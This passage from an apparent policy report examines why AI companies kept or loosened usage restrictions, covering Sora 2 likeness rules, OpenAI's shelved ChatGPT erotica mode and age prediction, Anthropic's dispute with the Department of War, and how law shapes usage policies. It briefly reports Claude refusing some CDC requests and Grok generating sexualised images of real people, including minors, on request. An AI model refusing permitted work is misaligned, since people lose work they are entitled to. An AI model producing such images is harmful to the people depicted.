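King's estate, the actors and the studios could all point to particular videos and say whose face, voice or character was in them. They also had organisations to speak for them and could afford lawyers. All of them won concessions within three weeks of Sora 2's launch, before any court had ruled. It is hard to separate OpenAI's fear of a lawsuit from its fear of bad publicity, because the videos of King were embarrassing whether or not his estate had a good legal case.

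Talent agencies also solved much of the problem with opting out. Major agencies opted their clients out of Sora, according to Digital Watch's *MLK estate pushback prompts new Sora 2 guardrails at OpenAI*. An actor with a good agent might therefore never need to fill in the form.

The better-rules explanation partly fits, because OpenAI saw harm and responded. It can also explain why video of living people started with a stricter rule. But if OpenAI had concluded that mocking videos of the dead were harmful in general, it should have changed the default for all dead people. Instead, it stopped depictions of King and told other estates they could ask to opt out. Since protection went to those who had someone to demand it, the outside-backing explanation fits better.

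Politicians are easy to identify and can hire lawyers, and some of them write the laws, yet the opt-out for still images has apparently survived for more than 20 months. One possible reason is that the opt-out form gives each politician a private remedy, so few need to campaign for a general ban. Another is that many countries strongly protect satire of politicians, which makes a lawsuit less promising. Specific laws now cover sexual images of real people, but a law against fake images of bribery would be harder to write without also covering jokes. Much of the harm from such a fake also falls on voters, who aren't in the picture and can't use the form.

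Private individuals had the least power to object, and OpenAI loosened a rule that protected them five months after its concessions to Hollywood. At launch, Sora restricted uploads of photographs of realistic people. From March 2026, users could turn pictures of family and friends into videos after declaring that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI added watermarks and stricter filters to these videos but relied on the uploader's declaration as evidence of consent.

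## Why demand was not enough: sexual content for adults in ChatGPT

Most of the objections to sexual content reached OpenAI before it had released anything, whereas King's estate, the actors and the studios had complained about videos that people had already seen. In October 2025 Altman promised that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December. OpenAI missed that date and a later one, and in March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely. The only relaxation that took effect was a smaller change OpenAI had made to its written rules in February 2025.

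### What changed in the written rules

In February 2023 OpenAI's usage policy banned adult content outright. Since May 2024 the company has published a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists six rules, including "Don't respond with NSFW content". NSFW (not safe for work) content included erotica, extreme gore and profanity.

When OpenAI first published this rule, it included a note that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that sexual deepfakes were "out of the question, period", but when asked about AI porn in general, she said it depended on the definition (Michigan Public, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*, 2024). OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told Wired that the company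 did not intend to let its models generate porn, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. Both answers can be true only if some erotica isn't porn, a distinction OpenAI made again in 2026.

Each version of the Model Spec in the table below uses the same test case, in which a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train.

| Version | Rule on erotica | Acceptable answers to the train request |
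|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Forbidden, as NSFW content | A refusal |
| February 2025 | Forbidden except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where it is appropriate | A refusal or a story without explicit detail |
| October 2025 | The same, with "artistic" instead of "creative" | A story without explicit detail |

The change of 12 February 2025 narrowed the restriction on sexual content. A classicist who wanted help with an obscene Roman poem could now point to an exception. OpenAI (2025) was much less clear about what it meant by "creative" contexts, because it still classed an explicit story about sex on a train as a violation, even though such a story is creative writing. Fortune (2025) described the update as permitting written erotica in appropriate contexts. That matches the wording of the rule, but the train example suggests that OpenAI allowed less than that.

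A second change, to the authority of the rule on erotica, attracted less attention. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority to settle which one a model should follow when two conflict. In February 2025 the rule on erotica was at the "Platform" level, along with the rules on privacy and hateful content. In September OpenAI renamed that level "Root" and placed it above the "System" level, which had previously been its equal. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule, whereas OpenAI can switch a System rule on or off for particular products or users, for example by age. The version of 27 October (OpenAI, 2025) had the rules on privacy and hateful content at Root and the rule on erotica at System. From then on the company could have unlocked erotica for adults without rewriting the rule.

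It did not. The October version still contained, word for word, a February note about "exploring" how to let users generate erotica in age-appropriate contexts. Altman had by then promised erotica for December. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise two later updates to the Model Spec, from December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the rule on erotica.

### Altman's promise and the case for it

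Altman announced the plan in mid-October 2025, citing the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". Critics including the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation objected at once. According to Fortune (2025), Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to how society handles R-rated films. He also promised that OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

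The argument from freedom is fairly strong for text. When an adult asks for a story about fictional adults and reads it alone, there is no obvious victim. Bookshops sell such stories. Jang made a similar point in 2024, when she said sexuality and nudity mattered to some users' creative work. The point also follows from her later argument that AI company employees should not decide what other people may create.

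There was plenty of demand. OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* cites research from Brigham Young University that found about one in five American adults have chatted with an AI that simulates a romantic partner. The article also reports that the largest porn site had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, compared with 1.2 billion for Netflix. Neither figure measures how many people would pay OpenAI for sexual content from a chatbot.

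OpenAI also had competitors. Sexual content had been a top draw for AI tools almost since the 2022 boom (Fortune, 2025), although the companies that sold it early had run into lawsuits and abuse. One can argue that a careful company should supply it if people will get it somewhere anyway. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, accepted in 2024 that the risks were serious but thought it better for OpenAI to offer legal porn with safeguards than for people to get it from open-source models without any.

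### Delay and retreat

Many of OpenAI's staff and executives had not expected Altman's promise, according to Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal. That made an immediate launch unrealistic. The company moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users".

The plan also shrank to text only, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cites the Journal. A spokesperson described the expected result as smut rather than pornography. Limiting the mode to text removed the danger of sexual deepfakes, which had worried critics most in 2024. Tiffany Li, a law professor who studies deepfakes, said that year that abusive text was less invasive than abusive images, though she thought someone could use such text in a romance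 scam.

On 26 March 2026, after a report in the Financial Times, OpenAI confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely. The company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. Nearly everything known about the debate inside OpenAI comes from unnamed people who spoke to these two newspapers.

By their account, the objections came from several directions:

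- OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside researchers and experts, warned unanimously in January that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way in. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, feared a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. A former senior employee, quoted by Business Today (2026), said that AI should not replace friends or family and that the issue had contributed to their decision to leave.
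- Engineers had trouble with the models, which earlier training had taught to avoid sexual content. When they trained on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which proved hard to filter out.
- Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

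The advisers' point about dependence is harder to answer than the one about minors, because it applies to adults who have freely chosen to use the feature. OpenAI had already partly accepted it in the October 2025 Model Spec, which has a Root-level section discouraging language likely to make a user emotionally reliant on the model or isolated from other people. Since Root outranks System, an adult mode would have had to write erotica for someone night after night without encouraging attachment. A model can perhaps do that in a short story, but it seems much less likely to in a role-play that lasts for months, where attachment is part of the appeal.

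Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, also raised concerns about the plan, and the Journal reported that the company dismissed her soon afterward. According to TechRadar, OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to her concerns, and she disputes the reason it gave. The episode therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI punished dissent, but the company kept developing the feature after she and the council had objected.

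### Age prediction

To restrict erotica to adults, OpenAI needed to know which users were adults. It relied on age prediction, a system that estimates whether a user is over or under 18 from how they use ChatGPT, instead of checking everyone's identity documents. OpenAI introduced the system after families of teenagers sued the company, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP.

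The Journal is the source of the two figures that most later coverage repeated. At one point the system was taking about 12% of minors for adults, and around 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT every week. Multiplying them gives

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

minors a week whom the system would have treated as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

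The 12 million is an estimate of how many minors could have opened the feature, and fewer would have tried. Some of those would have faced another barrier if OpenAI had added an identity check. "Teenagers" may also include people aged 18 and 19. But minors could have learned to write like adults to get in, which would push the error rate up. The error rate also applied "at one point," so OpenAI may have improved the system before March.

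The calculation also leaves out adults mistaken for minors. An age predictor gives each user something like a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it treats the person as an adult. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT has 900 million adult users a week and mistakes 5% of them for minors. Then 45 million adults would have to prove their age or go without the feature. Minors would make up 12 million of the 867 million people let in, or about 1.4%. If OpenAI required a higher score so that only 3% of minors got through, it would let in 3 million of them, but it might shut out 15% of adults, or 135 million people. Keeping out more minors would therefore have meant shutting out more adults from a feature that was supposed to treat adults like adults.

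The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10%, which it takes to mean that one in ten users could end up in the wrong group. That rate covers all users, while the Journal's 12% covers only minors. Misclassifying 10% of a billion users would affect 100 million people, but most of them could be adults whom the system had taken for children. The lower percentage therefore doesn't show that the error rate for minors is below 12%.

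Some US states require platforms to verify age before they show adult material, so a mistake in checking ages could have had legal consequences as well as embarrassing OpenAI. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and in March it listed the suits among its main business risks in a document for investors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was examining how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies affect children.

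OpenAI kept developing age prediction after it shelved the feature. It had promised adults more freedom and teenagers tighter limits, but it delivered only the limits. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced principles under which the models refuse sexualised role-play with users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026 the company began automatically enrolling young users in a stricter version of the chatbot (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version that uses no romantic language, does not imply that it has feelings, and applies to every user under 18 whom OpenAI can detect.

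If the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the child gets the ordinary ChatGPT, which still declines to write explicit stories. The same error would have done more damage with an adult mode, because it could have given the child erotica.

Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature had no launch date yet and that ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotic content still applied.

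### What happened at xAI

While OpenAI was postponing its plan, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was already allowing sexual content in its chatbot, Grok. From late December 2025 into January 2026, users flooded Musk's social network, X, with pictures in which Grok had undressed real people, including minors. Axios reports that Grok generated illegal child sexual abuse material on request, and that users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent after xAI issued a safety patch.

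Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. According to TechSpot, threats of legal action and bans in some regions forced xAI to make changes. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then in mid-January stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. These restrictions did not end sexual content about invented adults.

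xAI therefore gave way on pictures with an identifiable victim and kept much of the rest, as OpenAI had done with Sora. The scandal concerned exactly what OpenAI had left out of its own plan, since a text-only mode cannot undress anyone in a photograph. Investors seem to have drawn a broader lesson. According to Axios, the events at xAI had spooked them.

A competitor with looser rules usually makes a strict rule harder to keep, because customers can leave. In the earlier inequality, Grok may have raised B, the business that OpenAI gave up by keeping its restriction. But Grok also gave OpenAI a recent example of the penalties and reputational damage that a loose rule could bring, so it probably raised L and R by more than B.

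### Outside pressure or better uses for the effort

OpenAI may have had more profitable things to do. It shelved the plan in the same week that it announced the end of Sora, and Sriram reported for Reuters that it wanted to focus on its core products. Investors were more interested in a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding tools for businesses. TechSpot describes both decisions as part of a move away from what the company called "side quests". Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios she thought OpenAI had chosen productivity over entertainment and did not want the pressure from regulators.

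This explanation fits the early March delay best, since OpenAI gave it as the reason when it announced the delay. NDTV, citing the Journal, lists competing priorities as one cause, along with internal caution and unsolved technical problems. The advisers' objections cannot have been decisive by themselves, because OpenAI carried on for about two months after hearing them.

But the explanation works less well for erotica than for Sora. OpenAI closed Sora largely because video used so much computing power, and text uses far less. Most of the work on the adult mode went into keeping children out and filtering illegal scenes, which OpenAI had to do because parents could sue, regulators could investigate and newspapers would report any failure. A small company that nobody was watching could have skipped much of this work and launched in December. So outside pressure created much of the work that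 made the feature unattractive.

The investors' complaint about "relatively small upside" fits both readings. Taken alone, it means that erotica was a poor use of engineers. But the investors were weighing that upside against the risk to OpenAI's reputation, and investors do not usually object to a risk-free feature just because its benefit is small. They also count as outside backing, and they raised their concerns before OpenAI decided. Outside backing therefore probably explains why OpenAI shelved the feature without setting a new date, while competition for engineers helps to explain the earlier delays.

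The other two explanations account for the retreat less well. No government agency wanted ChatGPT to write erotica, and the official pressure was for more protection of minors. The better-rules explanation fits the exceptions of February 2025, in which OpenAI allowed some legitimate uses and kept the rest of the ban, but it fits Altman's promise poorly because he announced a launch date before the company could reliably tell adults from children.

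The case is only weak evidence against the claim that usefulness pressure eventually wins. Demand was large across the whole market, but nobody has published an estimate of what it was worth to OpenAI, and the investors evidently thought it was worth little. The 1% test also requires that there be no legal penalty, and OpenAI might have faced one because of the lawsuits and age-verification laws. OpenAI shelved the plan less than nine months ago and can still revive it.

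Most of the legal support for the restriction concerns children. No law that OpenAI cited forbids a chatbot from writing an erotic story for an adult, and the company withholds such stories from adults mainly because it can't distinguish them from minors well enough. If age checks become accurate and cheap, the legal support will weaken. The concern about emotional dependence would remain, but it had not stopped the project when the advisers raised it in January.

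## A restriction kept at a cost: Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance

In early 2026 Anthropic refused the US Department of War and kept its last two limits on military use of Claude. The department was a customer with a lot of leverage over Anthropic, whereas the users who wanted erotica from ChatGPT had little over OpenAI when it refused them.

### What Anthropic had already loosened

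By then Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions on government work. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, when Anthropic began making exceptions to its usage policy for agencies it selected. Since March 2025 the department has also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners' platforms.

The fullest public account of the terms is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which ruled on Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. By January 2026, the usage policy for the department's work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Ordinary customers were still under the stricter public policy, so these uses were exceptions that required approval.

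Anthropic also accepted weaker safeguards for Claude Gov. The commercial version of Claude has filters that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring cannot block anything.

The government seemed satisfied with the arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

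### The two limits

The department's terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each prohibition in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

He objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. Agencies can already buy data about Americans without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of records that each reveal little into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up with this.

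His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He considered current models too unreliable to control weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. The ban does not cover a drone that finds a tank and waits for a soldier to approve the shot. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and Anthropic had offered to help the department make them more reliable, but the department did not accept. Anthropic might therefore lift this limit itself once its models improve.

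Both limits are narrow. Neither protects foreigners from surveillance, and Amodei wrote that Claude already helped the department with operational planning and cyber operations. The limits are also hard to enforce, because Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or change how a model behaves after supplying it, so it relies entirely on the contract.

### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them, but not the two on weapons and surveillance.

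Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, began exchanging emails and draft contract language on 4 December. Michael later said that at a meeting that day, Anthropic's leaders told him the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, Anthropic was willing to let even that limit be waived with its approval.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. Amodei published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers began to report the dispute.

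Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

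Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

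Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here". A day later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the talks had covered both a smooth handover and ways to serve the department within the two limits. He promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the handover. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked staff memo in which he had called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal with the department "safety theater".

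### What the designation does

A supply chain risk designation keeps a company out of certain government systems because officials fear someone could use its products to tamper with those systems. A typical case would be a foreign manufacturer that hides malicious code in a router. Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. He used the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain.

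The formal designation was much narrower than the orders on social media. For example, Hegseth's post would have forced a shipbuilder that used Claude for its payroll to leave Anthropic or lose its navy contracts. As Amodei read the designation, the shipbuilder only had to keep Claude out of its work for the department.

| Measure | What it stops | Result in court by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
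| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between Anthropic and companies that work for the military | Struck down; the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Supply to the department's national security systems | Struck down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Use of Claude in the department's systems, by the department or its contractors | Upheld 2–1; petition for rehearing pending |

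### What the refusal cost

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's reported annual revenue of nearly $20 billion. That is below the 1% threshold for usefulness pressure. If Anthropic had risked only the contract, its refusal would have been fairly cheap.

The punishment threatened much more of Anthropic's revenue. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department by 50–100%. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

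These are Anthropic's own estimates, and large losses helped its case. Lin also blocked the measures on 26 March, before they could do most of their damage. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the following months showed it had not suffered. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force at the time. In September Anthropic was still claiming billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The claim is hard to check because a company growing so fast can lose many customers and still report higher revenue.

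### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two places because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court.

Lin, who heard the other case in California, ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Much of her evidence came from the government's own statements. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

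She also held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition, which refers to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. She read this as covering hidden acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. She doubted that officials believed their claim. Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat on 2 March, then told it two days later that a deal was close. In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

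The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law's definition includes "otherwise manipulate", and the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, which requires no bad motive. On that reading, a supplier that openly restricts what its product may do can meet the definition.

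Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and she warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. At the May hearing she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Even Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, called Anthropic a "good corporate citizen" at that hearing, according to Courthouse News.

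The wording of the two laws explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Both courts considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, and the D.C. Circuit majority rejected that claim. When the same three judges declined to suspend the designation in April, they attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses (order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Lin thought the cause was the public criticism, and that officials would probably have quietly made a deal once they had made an example of the company.

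If Lin is right about the motive, another supplier that keeps such a limit without publicity might lose only the contract, but if the appeals court is right, it can be excluded for the limit itself.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands unless the full court intervenes.

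### Who should decide how a military uses AI

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should control military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that this control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military already depends on reserves control over lawful uses. The telephone call that Michael described illustrates the worry that an officer facing incoming missiles might have to ring a company in San Francisco for permission to use a defensive system.

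The D.C. Circuit majority also worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic gave Lin undisputed evidence that it cannot shut down or alter a model once the department has deployed it. The government then argued that the company might secretly alter a future version. A model can also refuse a task without anyone interfering, as the commercial version of Claude did with some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the department tests each new model before using it and could decline to install one it did not trust.

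A narrower rule could address much of the remaining fear of sudden interference by suppliers. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Trump barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying models that troops depend on unless the government approves. That rule does not punish a company for its position in contract talks.

The case for Anthropic is that a supplier should be free to refuse work it considers unsafe or wrong, particularly when it knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that companies should not be penalized for refusing to take part in mass surveillance. Guariglia (2026), writing for the group in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how people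 may use its technology are themselves protected speech. Her ruling therefore gives clearer protection to Anthropic's right to talk about its limits than to its right to set them.

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei said it was the department's prerogative to choose its contractors, and Lin (2026) left the department free to stop using Claude when she first blocked the measures in March. The two sides mainly disagree about what a supplier owes a military that already relies on it. The government's case is strongest when the military has to change suppliers during a war, but Anthropic answered much of that case by offering to continue supplying Claude. The case is weakest for agencies with no military role, where Trump also ended the use of Claude.

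Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell denied in February that the department was interested in either of the prohibited uses. Keeping the limits hurt Anthropic even if, as his denial implies, they blocked nothing the department planned to do and the dispute was about who gets to decide.

### Why Anthropic did not give way

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders believed what they said, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Amodei had warned about both dangers before the deadline, and the company told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development in the same month that it kept these limits, and it had the same founders and much the same staff when it made both decisions.

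As an explanation, the company's legal structure has the same weakness. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit. This made the refusal easier to defend to shareholders, but it did not require the company to refuse or prevent it from dropping its promise to pause.

Money explains the contrast better, because keeping the promise to pause could have cost Anthropic far more than losing the department's contract. The threat of a wider ban made the refusal riskier, but on 26 February Anthropic could not know whether Hegseth would impose it or whether a court would stop him. After its public statement that day, backing down would also have damaged its reputation.

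Pressure from staff may have mattered too, although Lin's account of the negotiations does not mention any. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests giving in could have made it harder to recruit researchers.

The outside-backing explanation fits this case poorly. No law required either limit. Former judges, retired officers, civil liberties groups and trade associations all supported Anthropic in court, but only after it had refused. Investors also contacted the company afterwards, with concerns about the designation. Lin's injunction then made the limits less damaging to keep, so the courts may help explain why Anthropic has kept them since, but not why it originally refused.

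### When the customer goes elsewhere

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on the day Trump banned Anthropic, and Google agreed to do the same in April. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to its chief technology officer, who expected to move the rest by the end of that month.

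Anthropic's written limits on Claude's use have held. Outsiders cannot establish whether they held in practice while the military was using Claude, and Anthropic largely cannot either. At least once, an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

The limits do much less to prevent mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If five companies sell models that can do the same job and four accept the department's terms, the fifth company's refusal disrupts the department for only a few months. The refusal would matter more if the other companies kept the same limits, or if the fifth company's model were much better than theirs. Anthropic's Mythos may have been that much better. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA started using it around April,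 only weeks after Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

The refusal may also have influenced the terms that competitors accepted. OpenAI's agreement contains conditional versions of both limits, and OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms while the dispute was in the news. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of this was due to Anthropic's example.

The department first asked Anthropic to drop the limits in autumn 2025, a little over a year ago, and Anthropic has kept them since. Under the earlier test, a company had two years to drop a restriction, and Anthropic's two years end in autumn 2027.

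## Does legal backing explain which rules lasted?

Anthropic kept its limits on weapons and surveillance although no law required them. One case can't show whether legal backing generally helps rules survive. That requires comparing rules backed by law with rules that aren't.

Very few laws specify what a company must put in its usage policy. Some laws punish only the person who misuses an AI system, as fraud law does when someone runs a scam with a chatbot. Others also punish the company that supplies the system, which gives the company a much stronger reason to keep its own ban. If a use is already a crime, deleting the ban doesn't make the use legal, so the survival of such a ban proves little by itself.

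*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. The table gives some of its results.

| Subject of the ban | Companies with a specific ban |
|---|---|
| Illegal activities | All five |
| Endangering children | All five |
| Abuse of the company's own platform | All five |
| Sexually explicit content | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google |
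| Undermining democratic processes | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Developing weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Anthropic |

Criminal law doesn't predict this pattern well. Sabotaging a power grid is a serious crime, yet only one of the five companies mentions it. All five forbid abuse of their own platforms, which protects the companies themselves. The other four still prohibit sabotage through a general ban on illegal activity. Davidson and colleagues also took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which probably makes the other three companies look less thorough. A comparison at one date can't show which rules last, so successive versions of the same policy are better evidence.

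### Child abuse material and intimate images

US law makes it a crime to produce, share or possess child sexual abuse material, and it requires online companies to report any they learn of. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their bans. In its November 2026 policy, OpenAI added sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, and any other behaviour that supports the sexual abuse of children. In June 2024 Anthropic told users not to "fetishize minors". It now also bans sexualising them, "including in fictional settings", and treats everyone under 18 as a minor whatever the local law.

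The bans on child sexual abuse material fit the explanation that rules last when they have outside backing, but they are weak evidence for it because companies face little pressure to drop them. No customer can lawfully pay OpenAI for such material. The bans may inconvenience a novelist who writes about an abused child, or a researcher who wants to train software to detect the material, but these problems are minor compared with the prison sentences and scandal that could follow if a company dropped the bans.

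The law gives less guidance on what a chatbot may say to a child. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which sets limits for customers using those models, bans the exploitation of children under a heading about violating the law. Yet the internal rules that told Meta's staff what its own chatbots could do allowed "sensual" chats with children, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*.

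The main US law on intimate images is more recent. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act is aimed at publishing, so it does not clearly apply to a company whose image generator made a picture that someone else posted.

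OpenAI banned non-consensual intimate content in its October 2025 policy and kept the same wording a year later. Anthropic's June 2024 policy did not mention such images, though its general ban on sexual content covered most of them. Its current policy bans them explicitly and also forbids users to "threaten to share" them, as the Act does. The Act may well have influenced that wording, but Anthropic gave up no business by adding it.

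### Article 5 and OpenAI's clauses on biometrics

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices, such as some kinds of facial recognition and social scoring (rating people by how they behave). It has applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $1.4 billion, or 1,400 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

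On 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 of the EU AI Act applied, OpenAI updated its policy "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". The changelog doesn't name the Act, so the connection is an inference from the date and the wording. By October 2025 OpenAI's policy contained five clauses that closely resemble Article 5, and it kept all five word for word in November 2026.

| Practice | What Article 5 forbids | What OpenAI forbids |
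|---|---|---|
| Judging people by their behaviour or traits | Scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Any such evaluation or classification |
| Predicting crime | Predictions about a person based only on profiling or personality | Nearly the same |
| Face databases | Building them by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV | Any database without the consent of the people in it |
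| Reading emotions at work or school | All of it, except for medical or safety reasons | The same |
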